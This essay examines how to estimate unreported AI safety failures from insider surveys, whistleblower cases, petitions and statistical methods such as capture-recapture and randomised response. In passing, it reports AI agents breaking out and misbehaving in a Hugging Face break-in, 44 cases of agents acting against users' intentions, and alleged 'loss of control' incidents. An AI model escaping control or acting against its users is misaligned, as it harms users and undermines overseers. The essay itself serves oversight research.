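In a hypothetical industry with 3,000 insiders, 300 (10 percent) know of an unreported safety failure. If they are angry about it, 10 percent of them might answer a survey, compared with 1 percent of the other 2,700. The survey would get 30 replies from people who know of the failure and 27 from people who don't. About 53 percent of respondents would therefore know of it, roughly five times the share among all insiders.

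If the same 300 people are frightened, perhaps only 1 percent of them answer, while 3 percent of their colleagues do. Only 3 of the survey's 84 replies then come from people who know of the failure. The company could cite that share, under 4 percent, as evidence that hardly anyone has heard of it.

The error is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of people who know divided by the number who don't. The odds among the replies equal the true odds, here 1 to 9, multiplied by a/b. Anger multiplies the true odds by 10, giving 10 to 9, and fear divides them by 3, giving 1 to 27. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so reminders that doubled both rates would double the number of replies without changing the error.

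A researcher who has only the 57 replies cannot tell whether they overstate the share of insiders who know of the failure, understate it, or match it. If 1,579 of the 3,000 insiders knew and 1.9 percent of each group answered, there would be 30 replies from people who know and 27 from people who don't, just as in the industry where 300 people know.

An open call causes extreme distortion because people with nothing to report have no reason to write. This puts b close to zero, so nearly everyone who answers knows of a failure, however rare failures are.

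People who answer may also hold back. Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied a global management consulting firm whose staff rated several aspects of their work and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20 to 41 percent of 44 sessions, depending on how high a rating had to be to count as favourable, a person gave a favourable rating and later voiced a substantive concern. Even in the interviews, people softened their concerns and limited how far they went. A survey of AI insiders with only tick boxes would miss such concerns. If 10 of the 30 knowledgeable people in the angry example ticked "no", the share of respondents who report knowing of a failure would drop from 53 to 35 percent. That is closer to the truth, but only because underreporting happens to counteract the bias in who answers.

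### What makes people answer or keep quiet

Most of the evidence about who speaks up comes from other industries. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields, including what seemed to have driven the person to speak and what seemed to have held them back.

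Who answers depends first on knowledge, because someone who saw only a fragment of a failure may not realise there is anything to report. At least 90 percent of the people in the sample understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and at least a third were executives. Volunteers will therefore tend not to report failures that no single person sees whole, like the OpenAI break-outs in their early weeks.

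Many of the best witnesses stay quiet because they were complicit, which makes failures look rarer than they are and skews the accounts that do arrive towards other people's wrongdoing. Still, between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers in the sample had taken part in the wrongdoing they reported, and Beri and Baker mention that people may speak openly to clear their names.

Dependence on a work visa can reduce replies without biasing the results. Suppose half of all insiders depend on a visa and answer at half the usual rate, whether or not they know of a failure. If visa holders know of failures as often as their colleagues do, the survey gets a quarter fewer replies, but the share of respondents who know of a failure is still accurate. Fear distorts that share only when it deters people who know of failures more than people who don't. It probably does, because people who know something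 damaging have more to lose by answering. And if one team consists mostly of visa holders, its failures may not appear in the replies at all.

Unvested equity has a similar effect, and vested equity can also keep people quiet. When The Irish Times reported on worried staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, both companies were planning to sell shares to the public within a year. An employee who holds shares at such a time loses money if a scandal lowers the price, even if the company never finds out who talked.

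Grievance and moral conviction make people more likely to answer. Of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's sample, at least 26 (87 percent) seemed to have at least partly moral motives and at least 10 (33 percent) had a grudge, so at least six had both. Someone who has just lost a promotion may describe a real failure accurately, but if aggrieved people answer more often, the replies will make management look worse than a fair sample would. A person with strong views on AI risk may also call something a safety failure that a colleague considers a sensible compromise.

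A person's job affects both what they see and who asks them. Safety researchers find failures through their tests, and they are more likely to know the people who run AI safety nonprofits. Product staff see launch deadlines, user complaints and systems that break after release. When a safety nonprofit recruits through its own contacts, as Palisade Research did for frominside.ai, test failures will look too common relative to faults in everyday operation. Friendship with the recruiter can bias the sample either way, depending on the group of friends. Friends may answer as a favour even with nothing to report, which raises b, but they may also share the recruiter's suspicions, which raises a.

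Several of these influences often act on the same person. Suppose that insiders who know of a failure are twice as likely as other insiders to answer because they feel strongly about it, and three times as likely because they know the recruiter. If the two effects are independent, these insiders are six times as likely to answer, so if they make up 10 percent of all insiders contacted, they will make up about 40 percent of those who respond.

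Journalists and publishers then choose which of the accounts they receive to print, and an engineer's account of tests that ran on time is not news. Some projects also select people through the wording of their invitation. Life With Machines' *AI Anonymous Tipline*, for example, collects stories from workers whose employers made them use AI, not specifically from AI developers' staff. It calls these workers "the people rolled over by the AI rollout" and promises, "We believe you." Workers who like their new tools are unlikely to feel invited, and none of the ten quotations at the top of the page is positive about AI at work. Even if all the stories are true, they don't show how most rollouts went.

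### What 30 famous cases can show

Beri and Baker's sample has passed through several of these filters. The table gives their main figures for people who spoke up, and shows whether fame has probably raised or lowered each one relative to the figure for everyone who reports wrongdoing. Some figures are ranges because the sources left some cases unclear. For example, 17 of the 30 people certainly suffered retaliation and 3 more may have, which gives 57 to 67 percent.

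| Finding | Share of the 30 cases | Probable effect of choosing famous cases |
|---|---|---|
| At least partly moral motive | At least 87% | Perhaps too high, since the press likes a sympathetic hero |
| Grudge | At least 33% | Unclear; Beri and Baker could not settle nine cases |
| Financial motive | 27% | Unclear |
| Made the first report inside the organisation | 50% | Too low, since a complaint that works internally rarely becomes news |
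| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% | Probably too high, since a dismissal makes a story |
| Harm to career | 43–57% | Probably too high, for the same reason |
| Sought anonymity | 13% | Too low, since unnamed people seldom become famous |

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, favours famous cases, and contains only people who reported successfully. Even if the lists were a fair sample of whistleblowers, 10 people with a grudge out of 30 would be compatible with a true share of 17 to 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

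The most serious of these limits is the lack of data on people who stayed silent. Without it, the finding that 87 percent of whistleblowers had moral motives cannot show that moral conviction leads people to speak up. If 87 percent of their silent colleagues had also thought the conduct wrong, moral conviction would not explain who spoke. Beri and Baker tried to fill this gap with notes on colleagues who kept quiet, but the notes were too thin and imprecise to publish as data.

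Beri and Baker also point out that some of their results match other research. A study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers found that the top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though their lawsuits entitled them to a share of any money recovered. This makes it less likely that fame alone produced the moral motives. But the pharmaceutical study also covered only people who had spoken, so it cannot show how they differed from those who had not. Beri and Baker call their finding that at least 90 percent of whistleblowers were insiders "compatible" with the SEC's figure of 62 percent, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the lists of famous cases leave out many outsiders.

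For AI, the sample is most useful as evidence of what can happen. People with grudges, people with principles and people who took part in the wrongdoing have all exposed serious misconduct, so a recruiter who turned away any of these groups would lose real cases.

### AIWI's list of anonymous AI cases

A more recent list for AI companies, AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, describes 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which people talked to journalists anonymously. AIWI chose them from 30 anonymous cases it had tracked because they "related to AI safety concerns". AIWI uses that phrase broadly, as sorting the 16 cases by subject shows.

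| Subject | Cases | What the sources described |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output, or rules that allowed it | 4 | Grok producing child sexual abuse material; Grok "undressing" people in pictures; Grok's antisemitic posts; Meta's rules allowing "sensual" chats with children |
| Safety testing | 1 | OpenAI cutting tests from months to days |
| Leadership and departures | 3 | Claims that Sam Altman lied to OpenAI's board; OpenAI closing a team; founders leaving xAI |
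| Military and government use | 3 | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon; xAI's Pentagon contract; officials using Grok to monitor federal staff |
| Leaks and critics | 2 | OpenAI's search for leakers; its subpoenas to nonprofits |
| Research and product claims | 2 | OpenAI holding back economic research; Meta's benchmark results |
| Data centres | 1 | Delays to OpenAI's Stargate project |

Five of the 16 cases, the four on harmful output and the one on testing, are mainly about a safety failure, if that means an AI system causing harm or a developer weakening or breaking a safety limit. A sixth, the reporting on Altman, includes such a failure as a detail, the claim that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without a safety committee's approval. The other ten, such as the delay in building data centres, are not about safety failures, though they may matter a great deal to the public.

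Of these five cases, only the one about OpenAI's shortened tests concerns the search for dangerous capabilities. The other four involve sexual or hateful content, which any reader can recognise as harmful. Such failures may be more common, but they are also much easier for a data worker to notice, a journalist to explain and an editor to print than a flaw in a test for biological risks. It is therefore unclear from the list why they make up the majority.

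Some of the sources were not AI company insiders. The report on Grok and federal staff relied on nearly 20 people who knew about the government's operations, and the report on xAI's contract relied on a former Pentagon official. Sources in the subpoena case included nonprofit leaders who gave their names.

The list contains seven cases about OpenAI, six about xAI, two about Meta, one about Anthropic and none about Google DeepMind. (AIWI gave six for OpenAI and five for xAI when it announced the list.) OpenAI may have had more failures than its rivals, or it may have more staff who talk and more reporters who follow it. Google DeepMind's absence is only weak evidence of a good record, because a company whose staff never talk to reporters would also be missing.

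AIWI also compares the 16 anonymous cases with the six named whistleblowers it profiles, and concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure. Both numbers depend on AIWI's choices. It reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, and it counts Daniel Kokotajlo and the other people who signed the *Right to Warn* letter as a single case. AIWI found the anonymous cases in the press, so it could not have included an anonymous report that a regulator received and dropped without publicity. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that anonymous disclosures are increasing, though they may well be.

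### The dispute over former members of religious groups

Former staff supply much of what the public hears about AI companies, and people who leave an organisation in anger may not describe it fairly. Sociologists of religion have argued about this problem since the 1970s, asking how far to trust former members of new religious movements, such as the Unification Church, who told journalists and courts about manipulation and abuse inside.

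*Apostates and New Religious Movements* (1994), by the Oxford sociologist Bryan Wilson, makes the best-known case for distrusting former members. Wilson argued that an *apostate*, a former member who turns against the group, needs to justify both having joined and having left. Apostates therefore learn to tell an "atrocity story" in which others used deception or pressure to recruit them. Newspapers like these stories and repeat the old ones whenever a new one appears. Wilson had advised caution with such evidence in 1990, but in 1994 he went further, writing that neither an objective researcher nor a court could readily regard an apostate as a reliable source.

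Some episodes support him. In 1975 a young Canadian, Linda Epstein, signed a statement denouncing the Hare Krishna movement after three nights with "deprogrammers", whom parents hired to talk their children out of such groups. By the end of the year she had rejoined and said she had signed under duress. *Awful Disclosures*, an 1836 exposé of convent life presented as a former nun's memoir, was fiction.

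*The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members* (Kent and Swanson, 2017) presents contrasting cases. Ann-Eliza Young, a former wife of the Mormon leader Brigham Young, published a hostile memoir in 1875. Sociologists later cited it as an example of an atrocity story, but historians have confirmed many of its claims, including its account of a migration in which more than 200 people died. Kent and Swanson also examined two court cases between former and current members, and concluded that most of what the former members said was credible and that current members often lied.

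Two court cases refute the claim that researchers can ignore former members' testimony, but they cannot settle the argument over it, because the scholars who chose them had a stake in that argument. Other sociologists had criticised Stephen Kent for using the testimony of eight former Scientologists, although he had combined it with documents and other sources. In the 1990s the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki tested such testimony more directly by comparing accounts from former and current members of one group, and found the former members no less reliable. He studied only that group, though, and both kinds of account could be equally reliable but incomplete.

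Part of the dispute arose because scholars were asking different questions. David Bromley and his colleagues wrote in 1979 that the truth of atrocity stories did not matter for their purposes, because they were studying how such stories turned the public against a group. That is a legitimate subject, but an investigator still needs to check the stories. In 1998 Bromley divided people who leave into three types. A defector arranges the departure with the organisation, a whistleblower takes a specific complaint to an outside authority, and an apostate joins the organisation's opponents. A researcher who leaves an AI company could fit any of these types and be right or wrong about what happened there, because Bromley classified people by their alliances rather than the accuracy of their accounts.

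The sociologist Introvigne, who has long defended new religious movements against their critics, points out that public critics are a minority of the people who leave, and that some of them recruit others. Even a dozen accurate accounts of abuse therefore do not establish that most former members suffered it. The same objection applies to current members, whom researchers often treated as neutral witnesses. In 1993 a team of scholars studied the Church Universal and Triumphant without planning any interviews with former members. One of the scholars met about 30 of them at the end, after his wife happened to talk to one, but most of the team had already left, and the published study did not include the former members' allegations. An evaluator who talks only to the staff an AI company puts forward would make the same mistake.

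The sociologist Marybeth Ayella proposed treating witnesses who left a group the same way as those who stayed, because the people now around them shape what they say about the past. This idea is useful for interviewing AI insiders. Someone who left OpenAI for a campaign group regularly hears that the company is reckless, while someone who stayed hears that it is doing its best in a hard race.

### What changes when someone leaves an AI company

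Former employees cannot see what changed after they left, so they may describe faults that the company has since fixed and miss newer ones. Their outdated knowledge can make the company look either worse or better than it is. Hindsight is more likely to make it look worse. After the Hugging Face break-in, anyone who had seen the agents' odd notes in May could easily remember them as an obvious warning, even though the notes may have looked like a minor bug at the time and the colleague who ignored them may not have been careless.

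A new job can make someone more or less willing to talk. Someone who now works for a rival gains if the old company looks bad, while someone whose start-up depends on the old company's models has reason to say nothing. Others make a career of the issue they raised. According to AIWI, three of its six named whistleblowers founded organisations that work on holding AI companies to account. They would have a lot to lose if they later decided they had exaggerated, though this does not make their accounts false. Another of the six, Lukasz Krupski, won both of his legal cases against Tesla and still cannot find work.

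Former staff are usually freer to speak than current staff, so they answer more often. A sample that mixes the two groups will therefore contain too many people who were unhappy enough to leave and too much information about the past. Excluding former staff could be even more misleading if current staff stay silent out of fear.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 is a single test case for these ideas. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which he criticised just as sharply. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he worked on pretraining, the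 first and largest stage of training a model, so he was not one of the safety researchers who usually give such warnings.

Coxon does not fit Wilson's description of the apostate well. He did not claim that Anthropic had deceived him. He feared that the company would have to cut corners later, under pressure to race, but he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Someone looking for revenge would probably have left out that admission, because it weakened his case.

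The reactions of Coxon's colleagues are better evidence than his motives. The Irish Times quoted a second message from an Anthropic group chat, "Jacob took the group chat public", whose writer then called this a good thing. Huamani (2026), in *Gambling with our lives*, reported that two current Anthropic employees had publicly agreed with him. Coxon and some of those who stayed held the same opinion and differed mainly in what they were prepared to do about it. Researchers who dismissed him because he had left would have missed a view that at least some of the staff shared.

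People choose to join a private chat about AI risk, so "what we've all been saying" may reflect the views of the chat's members more than those of the company's staff. The Irish Times also reported that some AI workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the safety chats they belonged to. If the same people appear in many letters and chats, counting each appearance separately exaggerates how many people are worried.

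Publicity distorted the case in other ways. Huamani wrote that Coxon had spent a total of three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Fortune's headline for the article gave him three years at "the lab". This made him sound like an Anthropic veteran, though he had been there for four months. His posts also warned about where the industry was going but didn't describe an unreported failure. Even so, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, logged his resignation in its monitor as an AI "incident or hazard" (*Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks*, 2026). Anyone who counts the monitor's entries to see how often AI goes wrong would count a resignation along with the break-ins.

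### How many staff signed the petition

A staff petition in summer 2026 asked the US government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, wrote in a post that thezvi reprinted that she and 1,385 others had signed it. She was "guesstimating" that the signatories made up about 8 to 10 percent of all employees at the leading labs.

Her guess implies that these labs have between about 13,900 and 17,300 employees. The percentage depends heavily on who is included. It would be under 5 percent if the total were 30,000, because it included contractors or more of Google's staff, and almost 14 percent if the total were 10,000.

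By Wang's figures, more than nine out of ten employees did not sign, and it is hard to know why. Some surely disagreed. Others may never have seen the petition, may have feared for their jobs, or may have wanted a slowdown without government involvement. A signature also doesn't mean that the person knows of an incident. An employee can want slower development after reading the news, and an engineer who watched a monitoring system fail may oppose any pause. The petition is good evidence that well over a thousand people were willing to support this demand, far more than had spoken to reporters, but it doesn't measure how many had seen something go wrong.

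### A survey in which 82 percent had kept silent

An October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, appeared to measure silence directly. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported that 82 percent of AI workers had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and that 54 percent had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity.

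The question was broader than the headline. It covered "safety, capability, or accuracy concerns", so an engineer who once failed to mention that a chatbot got dates wrong would count among the 82 percent. Some of the 82 percent may have kept quiet in a meeting but told a manager later. A single silence at any point in a career is enough for a yes, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many safety failures go unreported.

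Before applying the number to OpenAI or Anthropic, a reader would need to know whom the agency counted as an AI worker. The term could mean people who train the most powerful models, or anyone at a company that sells software with a chatbot in it. How the agency found these people, how many it invited and what the invitation told them matter just as much. The result also depends on whether the total included people who never had a concern, since they had nothing to keep quiet about.

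Of the survey's respondents, 72 percent said they would personally support a pause on AI capability, while Wang guessed that 8 to 10 percent of lab staff had signed a petition for a slower pace. The survey and the petition involved different groups and different requests, and ticking a box takes less courage than signing a petition. Both figures could be accurate without either measuring the share of lab employees who want a pause.

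The formula shows how easily a recruitment method could produce the headline figure. If 60 percent of AI workers had at some time kept a concern to themselves, and they were three times as likely as other workers to accept an invitation to a survey about staying silent, 82 percent of respondents would be people who had kept a concern to themselves.

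## Estimating how much goes unreported

Anyone estimating how much goes unreported has to decide what to measure. A survey can estimate the share of insiders who know of an unreported incident, but it can't count the incidents, because thirty people who each know of one may all have the same one in mind. A regulator may care more about the fraction of incidents that ever comes to light. Statisticians have worked on all of these problems in studies of animal populations, elections and corporate fraud. Their methods replace missing information with assumptions, some of which are much easier to defend than others when applied to an AI company.

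### Bounds that assume nothing about the silent

In the hypothetical survey of 3,000 insiders, 57 people replied and 30 of them reported knowing of an unreported failure. The economist Charles Manski argued that researchers should begin with whatever they can conclude without guessing what the missing people would have said. Write N for the number of insiders, K for the respondents who know of a failure and M for the people who did not answer. The true share p must then lie in the range

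K/N ≤ p ≤ (K + M)/N

Here 2,943 people did not answer. If none of them knows of a failure, the true share is 30/3,000, or 1 percent. If all of them do, it is 2,973/3,000, or 99 percent.

The gap between the two bounds equals the share of people who did not answer, so the method is nearly useless when most insiders don't answer the survey. It works much better for a single team where most people answer. If 15 of a team's 20 members answer and 9 of them know of the failure, the true share is between 45 and 70 percent.

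The bounds still require honest answers and a known number of insiders. Without a reliable count of insiders, it is safest to report the larger survey's result as a number of people rather than a percentage. If the 30 are insiders and answered truthfully, at least 30 insiders know of a failure.

Assumptions about who answers can narrow the range further. If people who know of a failure are at least as willing to answer as their colleagues, perhaps because they are angry, the true share is at most the 53 percent found among the replies, and the range shrinks to between 1 and 53 percent. If fear makes them less willing to answer, the true share is at least 53 percent.

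A researcher who does not know whether anger or fear has the stronger effect can still set bounds on the bias. In the earlier examples, angry insiders answered at ten times their colleagues' rate and frightened ones at a third of it. If the true ratio lies between these, the selection formula gives a true share between 10 and 77 percent. That range is wide, but a critic who thinks a ratio of ten is absurd can substitute another and recalculate. Evidence for any particular ratio is hard to find, because an anonymous survey leaves no record of which people who knew about an incident chose to answer.

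### Heckman's correction

Economists often try to get a single number from such data with James Heckman's 1970s method of correcting for selection. In a version for yes-or-no answers, each insider has a willingness to answer, u, and an exposure to failures, v. An insider answers if u is above some threshold c, and knows of a failure if v is above another threshold t. The model assumes that u and v follow bell curves with correlation ρ. A positive ρ means that people who know of failures tend to be more willing to answer.

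The answer rate determines c. That leaves t and ρ unknown, but a single survey gives only one more number, the share of all insiders who both answer and know of an unreported failure. Many combinations of t and ρ fit that share equally well. To estimate t and ρ separately, the researcher needs something that changes how many people answer without changing what they know.

Suppose the researcher randomly splits the 3,000 insiders in half. The first half receives a plain invitation, and 60 people answer, 30 of whom know of a failure. The second half receives the same invitation with a promise of $50 to charity for each reply, and 300 people answer, 75 of whom know of one. The share who know of a failure falls from 50 to 25 percent as more people answer, which suggests that the people most willing to answer are also more likely to know of one. Heckman's model extends this trend to the people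 who didn't answer and gives an estimate that about 7 percent of all insiders know of a failure.

Most of that precision comes from assuming bell curves. Manski's bounds, which don't require that assumption, run from 5 to 85 percent for the second half of the same data. If a few dozen frightened people know a great deal and would not answer however much they were offered, the smooth trend is wrong, and no one could tell from the replies.

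Random assignment matters because existing groups seldom differ only in their willingness to answer. Managers might answer less often than engineers, for example, but they also learn of different incidents, so comparing the two groups would mix up what people know with what they are willing to say. Assigning an offer at random avoids this problem because who receives it is unrelated to what they saw beforehand.

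Sending reminders to a randomly chosen group would serve the same purpose, but it would break the promise not to write again, which a fair first message should include. The researcher could vary the length of the questionnaire instead. Any such test needs a list of insiders to divide at random, which companies have but outsiders rarely do.

### Comparing two lists of incidents

Capture-recapture estimates the number of incidents instead of the number of people who know about them. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch.

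Suppose a journalist learns of 12 incidents at AI companies over a year and a nonprofit learns of 9, with 4 in common. Together they know of 17. The journalist had heard of 4 of the nonprofit's 9 incidents. If that fraction also holds for all other incidents, the journalist's 12 are four ninths of the total, which is therefore 27. In general, with lists of n1 and n2 incidents and m in common,

estimate = n1 × n2 / m

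This formula tends to give too high a figure when the lists are short. The statistician Douglas Chapman's version corrects for that:

estimate = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

The estimated total is 13 × 10/5 − 1 = 25 incidents, so about eight would be missing from both lists. The standard error is nearly 6, so any total from 17 to the mid-thirties would be plausible.

The calculation requires the two lists to be independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one does not affect its chance of being on the other. The lists must also cover the same companies and period, and use the same definition of an incident. Small departures from these conditions change the result a lot.

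| What happens | Journalist | Nonprofit | In common | Chapman's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 12 | 9 | 4 | 25.0 |
| A shared source tells the nonprofit about three more of the journalist's incidents | 12 | 12 | 7 | 20.1 |
| The researcher mistakes two accounts of one incident for separate incidents | 12 | 9 | 3 | 31.5 |
| Insiders who use one channel avoid the other | 12 | 9 | 2 | 42.3 |

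Shared sources are the most likely problem in a field where a few thousand people know one another. In the second row, the two organisations still know of only 17 incidents between them, and the real total has not changed. The estimate falls because a source who talks to both organisations makes the nonprofit's list look more complete than it is. With three or more lists, a researcher can model some of this dependence, but would need more incidents than most AI channels are likely to receive.

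The estimate also comes out too low when some incidents are more conspicuous than others. Suppose there were 50 incidents. Twenty were conspicuous, and the journalist heard of half of those and the nonprofit of 40 percent. The other 30 were obscure, and the journalist heard of one in 15 and the nonprofit of one in 30. On average, the two lists would then contain 12 and 9 incidents, with about 4 in common. These are the same numbers as before, so the estimate is again about 25, half the true total.

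Some incidents have no chance of reaching either list. If only the four managers who overruled a safety test know about it, and none of them would ever tell anyone, the incident can't affect the estimate. There could be forty such incidents, and the estimate would still be 25. Capture-recapture therefore estimates how many incidents could have been reported through these channels, and the result is usually a minimum for the real total.

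False reports cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. An invented incident will probably appear on only one list, so it lengthens that list without adding to the overlap.

METR documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The cases appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed non-public information. A nonprofit could compare these cases with the incidents that insiders reported to it from the same companies and period. It would first have to decide which descriptions refer to the same event, which is difficult when insiders leave out dates and project names to protect themselves.

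A state could do this more easily. Wei and Heim note that California's SB 53 requires reports from developers and also sets up a hotline for the public. They recommend separate reporting systems for different groups, partly because one group may confirm or add to what another has reported. California could compare the two sets of reports without revealing either. But the two might not be independent, since an insider has most reason to call the hotline when the company has not filed a report. The overlap would then be too small and the estimate too high.

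### Survey questions with a built-in excuse

Some insiders will answer a survey but deny knowing anything. Randomised response tries to make honesty safer by giving every "yes" an innocent explanation.

In the *forced-response* version, each person rolls a die in private before answering, "Do you know of a safety incident that your company has not disclosed?" Anyone who rolls a 1 says yes and anyone who rolls a 6 says no, whatever the truth. Everyone else answers honestly. If p is the true share who know, the expected share of yes answers is 1/6 + (2/3)p, so

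p = (observed yes − 1/6) / (2/3)

If 60 of 200 people say yes, the observed share is 30 percent and the estimate is 20 percent. The die adds noise, so the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 if all 200 people answered a direct question truthfully.

This method protects respondents only partly. In this example, 56 percent of the people who say yes actually know of an incident, compared with 5 percent of those who say no, so an employer who obtained the individual answers would know whom to watch. The survey should therefore still avoid collecting names, and respondents should roll their own die, because the survey's website might record the rolls of an online one.

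The estimate also depends on people following the instructions. An engineer who knows of no unreported failure may roll a 1 and refuse to give the required yes, for fear of looking like a leaker. If a tenth of all respondents said no regardless of the die, the share of yes answers would drop from 30 to 27 percent and the estimate from 20 to 15.5 percent. With enough refusals, the estimate can be negative.

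In a *list experiment*, which doesn't need dice, a researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups and asks how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. One group might see four harmless statements, such as "I have worked here for more than two years" and "I went to a conference this year." The other group sees the same four plus a fifth statement, "I know of a safety incident that my company has not disclosed." If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second's is 2.1, the difference suggests that 20 percent know of an incident.

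This works only if adding the fifth statement does not change how people answer the other four, and if they count the fifth honestly. Anyone who answers "five" reveals that the fifth statement applies to them, so the researcher should choose four harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of one person.

The main difficulty with using a list experiment at AI companies is that it needs many respondents. If individual counts typically vary by about one statement, 200 respondents split into two equal groups give a standard error of 14 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 1,600 respondents, more than half of the 3,000 insiders in the hypothetical industry, whereas forced response would need only 200.

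Tests of these methods against known facts have produced conflicting results. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion amendment, then compared the answers with the official count. Direct questions considerably understated the vote against the amendment. The indirect methods came much closer, and randomised response was among the most accurate.

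Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More Is Not Always Better*, got a much less encouraging result. They had several thousand online workers play dice games for money, designed so that the researchers could tell who had cheated, and then asked the workers about cheating. Forced response did not produce more honest answers than a direct question. In another variant, the *crosswise model*, people say only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same. This method produced more admissions from cheaters, but also more false admissions from people who had not cheated.

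The second study is the more demanding test because Höglinger and Jann could check individual answers and count both false denials and false admissions. An official vote count shows only whether the total is right, and it can be right because the two kinds of error cancel out. But the online workers had little to fear from admitting that they cheated in a small game, so a method meant to reduce fear could make less difference. Neither study involved people who might lose several hundred thousand dollars a year for a truthful answer.

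A sensible survey of AI insiders would ask half the respondents a direct question and the other half a forced-response question. If both halves produced an estimate of about 20 percent, the researcher would have no sign that fear was distorting the direct answers. A much higher estimate from the forced-response question would suggest that people asked directly had been holding back, though careless answers could also raise it. Neither question corrects for the people who never open the survey.

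### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Economists studying corporate fraud have the same problem, because they only see the frauds that somebody exposes. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) gets around it by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen had audited the energy company Enron, and after Enron's fraud came to light, a jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice, a verdict that the US Supreme Court later overturned. Andersen stopped auditing public companies, and all of its clients had to find new auditors.

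The new auditors had good reason to look hard for old problems, because they didn't want to be blamed for them later. Investors and journalists were also suspicious of any company Andersen had audited. Frauds that might have stayed hidden at these companies therefore became much more likely to come out.

Suppose that 20 in 1,000 ordinary companies have a fraud exposed, compared with 60 in 1,000 former Andersen clients. If the two groups committed fraud equally often, the difference must come from the extra scrutiny. Write d for the share of frauds that come to light in normal times. Since nobody can detect more than all of the frauds at Andersen's former clients,

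d ≤ exposure rate at ordinary companies / exposure rate at former Andersen clients

In this invented example the ratio is 20/60, so at most a third of frauds are detected in normal times. If the new auditors missed half the frauds, the real figure would be a sixth. Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found a ratio of about a third in the real data. They estimated that 10 percent of large US public companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 14 percent.

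The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they had committed fraud twice as often, the ratio in the example could mean that as many as two thirds of frauds are ordinarily detected. Dyck, Morse and Zingales defend the assumption with comparisons from before Andersen's collapse, in which its clients looked much like those of other auditors.

A similar event in AI would have to expose some developers to much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't qualify, because people searched for OpenAI's agents after those agents had misbehaved. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation into AI labs. It may uncover a great deal, but an investigation of the whole industry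 leaves no developers under ordinary scrutiny for comparison.

A closer parallel would arise if several developers bought their monitoring software from one firm, the firm collapsed over a scandal at one of them, and the other customers had new specialists re-examine a year of logs. Researchers could then compare the failures revealed at those other customers with the failures revealed at developers that used different software. They would still have far fewer companies than Dyck, Morse and Zingales did, so a bad year at one developer could determine the result. Comparing teams or products would give a larger sample, if the old logs still existed.

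A lawsuit could provide a simpler measure for one company. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case produces a reliable list, anyone can check how many of the 80 incidents were already public. If 16 were, the public would have known of 20 percent. That figure would describe only one company, which had attracted a lawsuit, and would leave out any incidents missing from OpenAI's records.

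Regulators can estimate how much goes unreported through random audits, without waiting for a scandal. Suppose a company runs 50,000 agent tasks in a month and reviewers examine the full logs of 500 chosen at random. If they find ten incidents and staff had already reported three of them, the company's own reporting catches roughly 30 percent. Ten incidents are too few for a precise figure, but the estimate doesn't depend on who volunteers to answer questions.

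Reviewers can miss incidents too. METR and Redwood Research had so much material from the Hugging Face case that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If reviewers overlook the same obscure incidents as staff, the company's reporting will look more complete than it is.

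### Drawing names from the staff list

An outside assessor working inside a company could remove the biggest flaw in most insider surveys, which is that respondents select themselves. The assessor would draw names at random from a complete staff list and interview each selected person privately. Angry or frightened employees would then be as likely to be selected as anyone else.

Suppose the company has 1,500 employees, the assessor picks 60 at random, and all 60 attend their interviews. If 12 say they know of an unreported incident, the assessor can estimate that 20 percent of all employees know of one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 30 percent. Those 60 interviews would tell the assessor more about the company as a whole than 600 answers to an open call.

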